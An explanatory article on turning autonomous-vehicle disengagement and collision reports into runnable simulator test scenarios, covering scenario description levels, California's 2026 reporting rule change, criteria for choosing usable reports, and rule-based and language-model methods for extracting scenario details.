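# Turning disengagement reports into executable test scenarios for autonomous vehicles

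## What a disengagement report says and what a test scenario needs

A disengagement report is a short written record of a moment when a self-driving car under test went back to manual control. Researchers and developers convert these reports into scenarios for a driving simulator so that they can test a newer version of the software, or a different system, in the same situation. Most of the work, and most of the doubt about the results, comes from how little a typical report contains.

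### The system, the test driver and the takeover

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, within set limits, without a human driver. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5 of the six-level scale published by the engineering society SAE International. Cruise control and lane keeping fall below Level 3. The driving task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, and planning maneuvers. It does not include choosing the destination, according to *Express Terms* (2026), the text of the testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted this year.

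The "set limits" are the system's operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for: the area, road types, speed range, weather and time of day. A robotaxi designed for dry city streets is outside its domain in snow, so testing it in those conditions reveals little.

During early testing a human sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over at once. A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual driving. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the source of most public reports, a company testing with a driver had to record one when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. (California ended this reporting in 2026 because, in the words of the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful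 safety insights".)

Khan and colleagues found that human drivers started about 89 percent of the disengagements in the 2022 reports and 84 percent in the 2023 reports. Many of these takeovers were precautionary, since the companies had told their drivers to disengage whenever they had any doubt. So a disengagement means either that the software failed or that a person stopped trusting it, perhaps mistakenly.

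Such places are still worth going back to, but developers can't recreate the same situation on the road. The other cars have gone, and the next cut-in will come at a different speed and distance. Driving more miles and waiting for something similar is slow. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system is 20 percent safer than an average human driver. Companies with California testing permits drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). At that rate, 11 billion miles would take about 1,200 years. Simulation lets developers control a situation, repeat it exactly and include rare cases,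 which is why *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a key part of safety evaluation.

The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change what happens next. At each step, the simulator computes what the sensors would pick up, the ADS chooses how to steer and brake, and the simulator moves every vehicle accordingly. Playing back a recording of the original drive does not do this, and Zhong and colleagues point out that such playback quickly becomes unrealistic once the car under test leaves its recorded path. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded car behind will drive through the car under test.

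### One situation at three levels

A scenario is usually defined as a sequence of scenes over time, where a scene is a snapshot of the road, everyone on it and how they relate to one another. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing a scenario, which the field still uses. A car cutting in ahead, one of the situations that Khan and colleagues found in the 2022 disengagement reports, can serve as an example.

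A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "The ego vehicle is in the left lane of a highway. A slower car in the right lane moves into the left lane, close in front of it." The ego vehicle is the one that the system under test drives. Safety engineers can read, discuss and change the description, but a computer can't run it.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. Words for relations become conditions on those parameters. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck, and "follows" becomes the requirement that the truck's position along the lane be greater than the car's. For the cut-in, "slower" becomes the condition that one speed is below the other. A logical scenario can also include probabilities, so that common speeds come up more often than rare ones.

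A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. The figures below are only illustrative.

| In words (functional) | Range (logical) | Value (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway lanes | 3.5 to 3.75 m wide | 3.5 m |
| Ego vehicle in the left lane | 25 to 35 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Slower car in the right lane | 18 to 30 m/s, always below the ego vehicle's speed | 24 m/s |
| Close in front | Gap of 10 to 50 m when the car starts to move over | 24 m |
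| Moves over | Lane change lasting 2 to 6 s | 3 s |

Ten values for each of these five parameters give 100,000 combinations, minus those that break the speed condition, and real scenarios have many more parameters. Menzel and colleagues stress that only concrete scenarios convert directly into tests.

Even a concrete scenario does not fix the outcome, because different software versions can respond to it differently. In the example, the gap is 24 m and closes at 6 m/s, so the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 4 seconds. If one version holds its speed, it hits the other car 4 seconds after the lane change begins. If another version detects the car after 1 second, when the gap is 18 m, and brakes at 3 m/s², it matches the other car's speed 2 seconds later, with 12 m still between them.

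*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) observes that Menzel and colleagues' definition was ambiguous about whether "concrete" refers to the starting conditions or the whole course of events, and it separates the two. A trajectory-level concrete scenario is a function C(t) that assigns a scene to every moment, and it exists only after somebody has driven or simulated the event. An attribute-level concrete scenario fixes the starting scene S₀ and leaves the behavior models open. Once a tester chooses a set of models Φ, one for each vehicle, the run follows as Φ(t, S₀). In the example, changing the software changes one member of Φ, and the run ends in a crash or a near miss depending on which software is used.

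A disengagement report comes from a single trajectory, which the old software produced and a human cut short. To build a test scenario, a tester has to work backward to the starting scene and a rule for how the other driver behaves.

Neurohr and colleagues also describe an "abstract" level between functional and logical. At this level, the scenario writer states conditions (for example, at some moment the other car is in the ego lane, less than 4 seconds away), and software finds sequences of events that satisfy them. Several scenario languages now work this way.

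### What a runnable scenario contains

An executable scenario is a concrete scenario in a file that a simulator can run without further editing. In any file format, it must specify the following.

- The road: number and width of lanes, curves, junctions, surface, markings, signs and signals, and temporary changes such as a construction site.
- The starting position and speed of the ego vehicle and of every actor, meaning any other moving road user.
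- What each actor does, and the trigger that sets it off. In the cut-in the trigger should be the 24 m gap. If the other car moved over at a fixed second instead, an ego vehicle that happened to drive more slowly would meet a harmless lane change far ahead.
- Weather and light, which affect both the grip of the tires and what the cameras can see.
- The ego vehicle's goal. An ADS plans a path toward somewhere, and a system that means to take the next exit will respond to a cut-in differently from one that is going straight on.
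- A test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed.

Most of the physical entries correspond to the five-layer model of scenario contents that Zhong and colleagues use. Actions, events and the actors' goals are part of the definition of a scenario in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024). The oracle is added to the scenario to make a test case, which *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) gives the standard definition of as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. For the cut-in, a tester might require that the vehicles never touch and that the time to collision never drops below 2 seconds. The braking version above passes, with a minimum of 3 seconds, and the other version fails. The tester chooses the 2-second threshold, and a threshold above 3 seconds would fail the braking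 version too.

The California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), the form companies filed, has one row per event. Its columns are for the date, the vehicle's identification number, who or what initiated the disengagement, the type of road, and a "description of facts". Two yes-or-no boxes show whether a driver was present and whether the vehicle could operate without one. The form has no column for speed, position or outcome, so these appear only in the narrative description, if at all.

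*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reprints a row that the company EasyMile filed for November 30, 2020. The row lists the location as "Street" and the initiator as the system. Its one-sentence narrative is that the software detected "a collision hazard in the environment ahead" and triggered an emergency stop. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes a fuller row from the 2023 reports, in which a safety driver took over after judging the vehicle "too close to road/lane boundary". This row also includes a root cause ("object, lane detection or other issue") and a note on conditions.

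| Entry | EasyMile, 2020 | Lane-boundary report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A street | A lane or road edge, of unknown shape |
| Starting positions and speeds | Blank | Blank |
| Actors, actions, triggers | A hazard of unknown kind, somewhere ahead | Blank |
| Weather and light | Blank | Dry road, no bad weather; light blank |
| Ego vehicle's goal | Blank | Blank |
| Test oracle | Blank | Distance to the boundary, with no figure |

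It is unclear from the EasyMile row whether the system behaved correctly, because the description fits both a child and a drifting plastic bag. The emergency stop would have been right for a child but a fault for a bag, so the two tests need opposite oracles, with a new version expected to stop in the first and drive on in the second. The 2023 narrative is better on this point because the driver's complaint suggests what a failure would look like.

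Many narratives offer less than either. "Motion planning timed out", which Apple filed in 2019, describes a software fault but no traffic situation. Others are stock phrases. Khan and colleagues found 238 distinct descriptions among the 8,216 reports for 2022, and 304 among 6,562 for 2023. They also had to infer what other road users were doing from what the safety drivers had written. Ward mentions researchers who had earlier tried to build virtual test scenarios from the reports up to 2022, and who found those reports very repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct the event.

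A narrative that names a cut-in is therefore one of the good ones. It supplies the functional scenario but specifies none of the five numbers in the first table.

### Disengagements and collisions

Companies testing in California have also had to file a report for each collision, and researchers who want to build scenarios often use those instead. *Txt2Sce* (2025), a method for generating scenarios from text, starts from 387 collision reports that the DMV published between 2019 and April 2024. Each report has five sections, and the last describes in ordinary language how the vehicles behaved before the crash.

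Besides containing more detail, a collision report records an outcome. Two vehicles touched, at some place and in some order of events, so a tester can check whether the simulated run leads to the same contact, and "no contact" is an obvious first oracle. Disengagements usually don't involve a crash. Khan and colleagues cite a study that counted 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California between September 2014 and November 2018. Because the driver took over, nobody observed what the system would have done. It might have braked half a second later, or it might have hit the other car. According to Khan and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo has dealt with this by simulating what would have happened without the driver's intervention and disregarding the events in which nothing bad would have followed. This requires the vehicle's own data, which an outsider with the public report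 does not have.

However, collisions cannot replace the missing information, because they are few and exclude every situation in which an alert test driver prevented one.

### From the report to the safety argument

Engineers first choose reports that contain enough information to convert. They then extract the road, the actors and the order of events from the narrative, increasingly using language models, and fill in missing values from maps, traffic data or assumptions. They write the scenario file and its oracle, run one or more systems through the scenario, and compare the simulated event with the reported one. A developer that still has the vehicle's recordings can build the scenario from them and avoid much of the guessing.

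The test results may be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How much a passed test strengthens that argument depends on how closely the scenario matches the event in the respects that matter and how often such events occur per mile of real driving. The disengagement report alone doesn't provide enough information to determine either.

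## Choosing reports that can be converted

Very few disengagement reports contain enough information to build a scenario. In *Generating Executable Test Scenarios from Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements using Natural Language Processing*, Song, Anderberg and colleagues (2024) searched 183,182 disengagements reported to the California DMV and found 36 that they could use, about one in 5,100. Only half of the scenarios they generated reconstructed the event correctly. Because most reports are unusable, a tester needs a quick and consistent way to reject them.

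### The Lund project

The research began as a master's thesis at Lund University in Sweden. In *Turning Disengagement Reports Into Executable Test Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles Using NLP*, Anderberg and Olsson (2023) built a program that extracts information from the narratives with natural language processing (software methods for analyzing ordinary text) and tries to recreate each situation as a runnable scenario. In a Swedish summary of the thesis, *Testscenarier för självkörande bilar med hjälp av naturlig språkbehandling* (2023), they explain that the reports are useful despite their poor quality because they lead to tests that nobody would think up without them, such as one with a child riding a scooter in a circle on the road.

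The program writes its scenarios in OpenSCENARIO, an industry file format for describing what moves in a scenario. Nearly all the reports that couldn't be converted were ruled out before that step because the data quality was "substandard", according to the 2024 paper. If each of the 36 usable reports produced one scenario, about 18 scenarios were correct, or one for every 10,000 reports.

Song and colleagues concluded that the language processing itself worked and could be used on other data. The size of the first loss supports this, although a failure rate of one half among the best 36 reports is still high. The figure of 36 also depends on the method, because a program that has to find the road layout in the text will reject reports that a program with access to a map could keep. Language models have also improved a great deal since the thesis was written in 2023. A later Swedish project,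 described in NSC's *LLM Test Generation*, aimed to measure how well models such as GPT and Llama do the same job. A better model can recognize a cut-in from a clumsy description, but only if the driver mentioned it.

Many of the reports also repeat the same descriptions. By Khan and colleagues' counts in the previous section, each distinct description occurs about 35 times on average in the 2022 reports and about 22 times in the 2023 reports. After removing exact copies, a tester has at most 542 texts to read for the two years, which one person can do in a day or two. Another Lund thesis, *Unsupervised Learning-Based Test Scenario Selection using Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements* (Andersson, 2023), addresses only the selection step, using methods that find patterns in data without labeled examples.

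### Where public reports come from

Six public or partly public sources are worth knowing. Companies began filing the last two in the table only in 2026.

| Source | Useful entries | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports, to November 2025 | Road type, who started the takeover, short narrative | Location, speeds, outcome |
| California collision reports | Narrative of how the vehicles moved before contact | Few companies; only events that ended in contact |
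| Federal crash reports | Road type, movements before the crash, speed, narrative | Unverified entries, duplicates, redacted narratives |
| Federal crash investigations | Scene diagrams, damage measurements, recorder data | Few cases, mostly human drivers |
| California system-failure reports | Time, coordinates, cause codes | Actors and their movements |
| California hard-braking reports | Time, coordinates, object type, distance, closing speed | Lane, the vehicle's own speed, the maneuver |

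The disengagement reports lacked detail partly because companies did not write what the rule called for. The California Code of Regulations required a plain-language description of the facts, including weather, road surface, traffic and construction, with enough detail for a non-technical reader to understand the circumstances. An entry such as "Motion planning timed out" doesn't meet that standard. According to the California DMV, the reports covered only tests on the state's public roads, so they exclude simulation, private tracks, other states and any service running under a deployment permit. The last annual set covers the year to November 30, 2025.

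California's collision reports describe events more fully than disengagement reports do, and *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving software, reconstructs its near-accident situations from them. However, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) breaks down 793 of these reports by company and finds that two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, filed most of them. Cruise's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none after it suspended operations in October 2023. A test suite built from these reports will mostly contain the kinds of streets where those two fleets drove.

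The federal reports cover the whole country. Under Standing General Order 2021-01, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version of the order dates from June 2025. Companies must report serious crashes within five days and update those reports, and must report less serious ones monthly. NHTSA's form has fields for the vehicle's make, model, mileage and type of operator, as well as the road, the weather, each party's movement before the crash and the speed of the reporting company's vehicle.

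A report can be hard to convert when its narrative is redacted. A company can label the narrative confidential business information, and NHTSA then publishes the row with that text blacked out. The remaining coded fields might show that one car was turning left and the other going straight, but not which entered the intersection first. Under new rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing in the state have had to send the agency the full federal crash report since April 2026, along with a redacted copy and a justification for each redaction. The redacted copy is the one the public may be able to obtain under the state's public records law.

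*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should rank companies by counts from either the disengagement reports or the federal crash reports, since the companies drive different distances in different conditions. For a tester who only wants a situation to reproduce, that objection matters less than the other defects the paper lists. Entries may be incomplete or unverified when first filed, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same crash. A tester who doesn't merge duplicates will turn one crash into several tests and may mistake agreement between the reports for independent confirmation.

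NHTSA also sends investigators to a small number of crashes. They measure the scene and the damage and often download data from the vehicle's event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for the last seconds before impact. These case files come closest to supplying the numbers a concrete scenario needs. But most of the vehicles in them had human drivers, so the files usually describe a dangerous traffic situation without evidence that an ADS handled it badly.

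### California's change of rule

California stopped collecting disengagement reports when its new testing rules took effect on April 28, 2026. In explaining the change, the California DMV described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The old text, section 227.50, was narrower than that, because it covered only technology failures and takeovers that safety required. A driver who took over at the end of a planned run had nothing to report. Precautionary takeovers were harder to place, because a driver who is worried believes at that moment that safety requires it, and companies reported many of them. The DMV's description therefore fits what companies filed better than it fits the wording of the rule. (Anyone looking up section 227.50 today will find a rule about hearings.)

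Under the new section 227.56, a company reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Degraded performance counts as a failure. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't omit a failure just because a simulation predicted a harmless outcome, as Waymo had done with some disengagements.

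The narrower definition will probably remove many of the events that make good scenarios. Suppose a car cuts in, the software brakes late, and the test driver takes over. Every component may have worked as designed, and the fault may lie in how the software was designed to judge a gap. The term "malfunction" could be read to include or exclude this case, and the company decides which reading to use.

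Commenters who favored the change argued that the old system led to burdensome overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and the California DMV agreed, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (December 2025). In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, a study of takeovers in a research vehicle, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) conclude that analyzing disengagements is "vital" for finding weaknesses that standard performance measures miss, while also noting the criticism that California's reports had ambiguous definitions and little technical detail. These positions are compatible because the reports were a poor measure of safety but also the only public record of many situations that had troubled a test driver.

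The new form makes conversion harder still. In the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, each row has the permit type, date, time, latitude, longitude and one column for causes, which companies fill in with codes:

- 1, software issue
- 2, hardware issue
- 3, actions of other road users
- 4, weather conditions
- 5, road surface or traffic conditions
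- 6, construction
- 7, loss of communication
- 8, other emergencies
- 9, collisions

The form has no separate column for a narrative. Its dictionary and the regulation both still call for a plain-language description that a non-technical person can understand, but the column heading calls only for numbers. A company that enters "1, 3" has reported only that its software had a problem while another road user did something.

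The new form drops the old form's hint about the actors but adds a place and a time. Four decimal places of latitude and longitude fix a point to within a cell of about 11 meters by 9 meters in San Francisco. This is enough to find the intersection on a map and download its layout, but not to tell which lane the vehicle was in. Testers can use the time to look up the weather and calculate the position of the sun.

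The hard-braking reports may be more useful. Companies must report any braking by the system on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour if it cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more and exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has fields for the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance, the closing speed, the reduction in speed and the highest braking rate.

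In the cut-in from the previous section, the software that detected the other car after one second braked at 3 m/s², too gently to report. Had it braked at 6 m/s², the company would have had to file a row listing another vehicle as the object, 18 meters away and closing at 6 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. But the row would be the same if a slow car had been in the lane all along, and it doesn't include the ego vehicle's speed. These reports also cover only what the software did, so they leave out cases where it failed to brake and the driver had to.

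The object type can be "no recognized object". Several such rows at one location would suggest that the software brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps because of a shadow or an overhead sign. These reports are good candidates for a test in which the vehicle should drive on.

The new data will take time to accumulate. Collision reporting started at once, but monthly reporting on system failures and braking starts on August 26, 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Takeovers between the end of November 2025 and that date seem to be missing from both the old reports and the new ones. The rules may also change again, because the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and some state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

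The archive of disengagement narratives from 2014 to 2025 is closed for now, so it records the behavior of older software.

### Sorting reports by cause

Before choosing individual reports, researchers usually sort them by cause. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that collected the California reports from 2014 to 2020 and extracted cause-and-effect pairs from their text. In the EasyMile row quoted earlier, the hazard ahead would be the cause and the emergency stop the effect. Developers with access to full test data still did much of this sorting by hand in 2025. *Automated Classification of ADS Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the manual sorting of takeovers and tries to replace it with eight neural-network classifiers, each trained to make one yes-or-no decision.

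The "cause" of a disengagement can mean the part of the system that failed, such as perception (detecting and tracking objects) or planning (choosing a path), or it can mean the situation on the road, and only the situation helps with writing a scenario. A tester who knows only that planning failed can examine that software but doesn't know what to put in the simulator. If the tester knows that a car cut in, that is enough for a functional scenario, even if nobody ever learned which component was at fault. The typology that Khan and colleagues made from the 2022 and 2023 reports includes road situations of this kind, so it is a better starting point for conversion than a list of failed components, even though it rests partly on inference.

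Of California's nine codes, code 1 refers to the vehicle, codes 3 to 6 mostly refer to the road, and code 9 describes an outcome. Since companies can enter several codes, the most promising rows for a scenario builder are those that combine code 1 with code 3, 5 or 6.

Software can find the cause in the second sense directly from recordings. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving software from its own disengagements, predicts a range of likely movements for each nearby object and looks for one that moved outside its range. In one scene with many parked and moving vehicles, it identified the car that cut in and the moment that car began to overtake. If no object stands out, the method classes the takeover as "casual", meaning that nothing on the road explains it.

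In a test on 2,400 frames of casual takeovers, the method classified 92.5 percent correctly, and 99.7 percent once the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 meters could cause a takeover. That assumption suits slow city traffic, but on a highway it would exclude the car in the running example, which starts to cut in 24 meters ahead. The analysis also requires tracks, which a one-line narrative doesn't contain.

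### How cautious drivers shape the record

The study by Seegert and colleagues shows how often a nervous driver can take over unnecessarily and what is needed to detect these takeovers. They equipped a Volkswagen van with a modified version of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and drove it around a 9.9 km suburban route near Munich with city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. Over four days in September 2025, they completed 26 rides totaling 236 km, with a safety driver at the wheel and a remote operator on call. They recorded 30 disengagements, about one every 8 km.

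An expert then reviewed the recordings of each event and assigned a cause. Perception accounted for 12 of the 30, planning for 8, hardware for 3 and localization (the system's estimate of its own position) for 1. The remaining 6 were over-cautious interventions in which the recordings showed no fault in the system. With so few events, the share of unnecessary takeovers on such drives could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to more than a third. The events also come from one route and one prototype, and commercial companies that instruct their drivers differently will have a different share. Still, a fifth of these events would have misled anyone who assumed that each takeover marked a software failure.

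The researchers also sorted the events into five severity categories, which are a good guide to what a converted test could show. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, not part of their study.

| Category | What the recordings show | What a test should check |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A crash or similar was highly probable without the takeover | No contact, no departure from the road |
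| Precautionary | The system misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered | The misbehavior itself, such as too small a gap |
| Regulatory violation | The vehicle was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger | Compliance with that rule |
| Operational deadlock | The vehicle stopped safely and could not go on | Reaching the goal within a time limit |
| False positive | The system was driving safely and legally | Continued safe driving |

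A "no collision" oracle would catch only the critical failures. The old software would pass it in most of the other cases, so a pass by the new version in those cases would not show improvement. Deadlocks were a large part of the Munich record, mostly because a parked vehicle blocked the lane. A simulated vehicle stuck behind a parked van would pass this oracle because it doesn't collide with anything.

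A false positive can still become a useful test, since new software should handle the situation too, but passing it doesn't show that a problem was fixed. A developer can check for false positives by running the old software version through the scenario first. Outsiders don't have the old version, and they can't tell from the narrative which kind of takeover it describes. For example, "Driver took over because the vehicle was approaching a parked car too fast" could belong in at least three rows of the table.

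Drivers' caution also changes over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may become less frequent as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system stays the same. In *Automated vehicles’ safety*, Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025) studied the California reports and found that drivers' perceptions, the environment and the character of the company contribute to disengagements alongside technical failures. So the record probably contains too many situations that look alarming from the driver's seat and too few in which the driver trusted the system and got lucky. A tester can't correct for the missing situations by choosing reports more carefully, because nobody reported them.

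### Deciding whether to keep a report

Filtering on coded fields is the easiest way to start, but it can remove the wrong reports. To choose road types for its test scenarios, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2025 and dropped those with no road type. A stricter filter also dropped crashes in which the other party was parked, stopped, reversing or of unknown movement, and the strictest dropped those with no reported injury as well. This leaves severe crashes between moving vehicles, which may suit some studies, but it would discard every crash with a parked vehicle, the obstacle behind many of the Munich van's planning failures.

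Reading the narrative is slower and needs a rule for missing details. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares ADS crashes with those of human drivers, uses a strict rule for coding crash narratives. It records only what the text supports and enters "unknown" for details the text doesn't give. Its crash types also give scenario builders useful terms, since most of them specify how the two parties' paths met, such as a rear-end crash, a turn across the other's path or a sideswipe in the same direction.

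Applied to conversion, this suggests the following checks, in an order that disposes of most reports early.

1. Is this a separate event? Merge crash reports that share a date, place and vehicle. Group identical disengagement narratives and convert each group once, keeping a count of its members.
2. Was an ADS driving? The federal data include crashes with Level 2 assistance, in which a human was responsible for watching the road.
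3. Does the text describe something on the road? A timeout or a lost connection is a reason to test the software by deliberately causing the same fault, but it is not a traffic scenario.
4. Does it identify the kind of actor or obstacle involved? "Vehicle", "cyclist" and "traffic cone" are sufficient, while "object" and "hazard" are not.
5. Does it state what the actor did in relation to the ego vehicle, or what the ego vehicle did wrong?
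6. Can the tester establish the road layout, from the text or from coordinates and a map?
7. Is it clear what the driver feared or what went wrong? Without this there is no basis for a test oracle.

Missing speeds, distances and weather shouldn't lead to rejection, because nearly every disengagement report lacks them and a tester can try a range of values. A report should be rejected if it doesn't identify the actor, because a tester can't use a range of values to cover possibilities as different as a child and a plastic bag.

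The checks give these results for the narratives mentioned so far, with the child on the scooter taken as Anderberg and Olsson describe it.

| Report | Actor or obstacle | Movement | What was feared | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyMile, 2020 | Unknown hazard | Unknown | Collision | Reject |
| Apple, 2019 | None | None | Unknown | Reject; test as a software fault |
| Lane boundary, 2023 | Lane or road edge | Ego vehicle too close to it | Leaving the lane | Hold until the road layout is known |
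| Child on a scooter | Child | Riding in a circle on the road | Collision, by implication | Accept |
| Car cutting in | Car | Moves into the ego lane | Collision | Accept |

Whether to convert a report depends on the purpose of the test. The lane-boundary report fails the sixth check if the goal is to reproduce the event, and only the company could supply the missing information about the road. The report is still good enough for a general test of lane keeping, since a tester can run the software on many curves and see which ones it drifts on. The tester should label the result as a scenario inspired by a report, because nobody can compare it with the original event.

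Two people should independently apply the checks to a sample of the reports, since people will disagree about what a narrative supports. It also helps to keep the rejected reports, with the reason for each. The reports that pass will come disproportionately from companies that write full sentences and from situations that are easy to describe in one sentence. If most reports about construction zones fail on road layout, for example, the finished test suite will contain hardly any construction zones, and the list of rejections will be the only record of why.

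## Extracting the road, the actors and the events from the text

A report that passes the selection checks is still a paragraph of English, and a simulator needs named fields with values. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses summaries from the Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN), NHTSA's database of crashes it has investigated in detail. One summary, about 190 words long, describes a Volkswagen heading west on a two-lane, two-way road in cloudy daylight and a Chevrolet heading east in the other lane. The Chevrolet's driver reportedly fell asleep and drifted left across the centerline, and the cars collided head-on.

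A person converting this summary by hand would start with the actors. "V1", "case vehicle" and "Volkswagen" all refer to one car, so they become one actor. The person would then match each action to the right actor, in the right order. "Drifted to the left, crossing the centerline" becomes driving on the wrong side of the road toward oncoming traffic, a maneuver that a simulator can reproduce. They could leave out the seat belt and the helicopter that took the injured driver to a trauma center. The road is harder to reconstruct because the summary gives the number of lanes but not the road's shape. The investigators' sketch shows that the road is straight. The summary also doesn't give either car's speed.

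Extraction usually turns the narrative into an intermediate representation, a structured and checkable description from which the scenario file is generated. Early systems produced it with hand-written rules, and most recent ones use a language model. Some researchers skip this step and have the model write the scenario program directly.

### Hand-written rules

*Generating effective test cases for self-driving cars from police reports* (Gambi, Huynh and Fraser, 2019) presents AC3R, the program with which later researchers compare their own work. According to *AC3R Demo*, the project's code repository, AC3R takes as input a semi-structured document with coded crash elements and a narrative.

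AC3R analyzes the grammar of each sentence to find its subject, verb and object. It then connects those words to traffic concepts using an ontology, which is a hand-built catalog of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. In "the front of V2 struck the front of V1", the verb marks an impact, the subject identifies the striking car and the object identifies the car it hit. AC3R then uses fixed rules to calculate a path for each vehicle.

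Rule-based extraction works as long as the report uses sentences that the rules cover. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang et al., 2024) tested AC3R on 150 NHTSA crash reports, first splitting the text into segments because AC3R can't take a raw report. AC3R identified the vehicles' actions correctly 44 percent of the time and the type of collision 12 percent of the time. *SAFE* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) found that AC3R could process only 19 of the paper's 50 reports, since it supports only rear-end and sideswipe crashes. It did well on those 19, reproducing 16 of the crashes in simulation, one fewer than the paper's own system.

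An unparsed sentence often leaves a blank field, which a tester can at least see. But a rule can also assign an event to the nearest available category even when it doesn't fit. For example, Luo and colleagues show that AC3R reconstructed a frontal crash as a sideswipe.

### A language model that writes the program

A language model can handle varied phrasing without a rule for each variant, so the most direct approach is to give it the narrative and ask for a scenario program. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) does this with Scenic, a programming language in which a speed or a position can be a probability distribution instead of a single number. Each run draws one value from every distribution, so one program yields many concrete scenarios. When a report omits exact values, the program can represent a word like "slowly" as a range. Previously, companies that wanted to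 ask "what if" questions about real crashes paid experts to reconstruct them, and *ScenicNL* cites one such set of 72 crashes from Arizona.

They use California's collision reports for automated vehicles, which are closer to this topic than most sources. In one example, they turn a report involving a cyclist into a Scenic program and run it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The usual failure is code that doesn't run, because scenario languages have strict rules and a model may misuse a command or leave a vehicle undefined. ScenicNL deals with this by splitting the task over several prompts, restricting what the model may generate, and feeding it error messages from the compiler, the program that translates the code and rejects it if it breaks the language's rules.

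Code that compiles can still describe the wrong event. If a report describes a car cutting in from the right and the model places it on the left, the program still compiles. Safa and colleagues consider this mismatch between program and report an unsolved problem in ScenicNL. A reviewer can find it only by reading the code, which mixes facts from the report with simulator choices such as the map and the vehicle model.

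Researchers are still improving the direct route. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) uses retrieval to add relevant material to the prompt, then refines the program over several rounds.

### A language model that fills in a form

Alternatively, the model can fill in a fixed form, and ordinary software can generate the code from it. The model then can't produce invalid code, and a person can check the completed form against the narrative in a minute or two.

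SoVAR, by Guo and colleagues, was an early version of this. Its form has ten fields, grouped into the environment, the road and the moving objects. The prompt for each group explains every field and adds rules to prevent common mistakes. For example, if a driver intended to turn right but crashed first, the model must leave out the turn. To see how much the prompts helped, Guo and colleagues also ran the same model, GPT-4, without them. These are some of the results on the 150 reports, as percentages correct.

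| Field | AC3R | GPT-4, plain prompt | SoVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 83 | 91 | 100 |
| Number of lanes | 71 | 76 | 93 |
| Type of collision | 12 | 90 | 91 |
| Starting lane | 25 | 73 | 77 |
| Actions before the crash | 44 | 55 | 76 |

The last row matters most for a test, and SoVAR scores lowest on it. Many of the errors involved actions that were only implied in the report, such as driving against the traffic when the text said "crossing the double yellow line". SoVAR then fits the vehicles' paths to the road available in the simulator. Scenarios from 200 reports led to 25 collisions caused by Apollo, Baidu's driving system, compared with 4 when the other cars followed random paths.

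*LeGEND*, also from 2024, focuses on the order of events. Its intermediate representation is a sequence of interactions that records the main events in a crash report and the logical relations between them.

### The Extended Scenic pipeline

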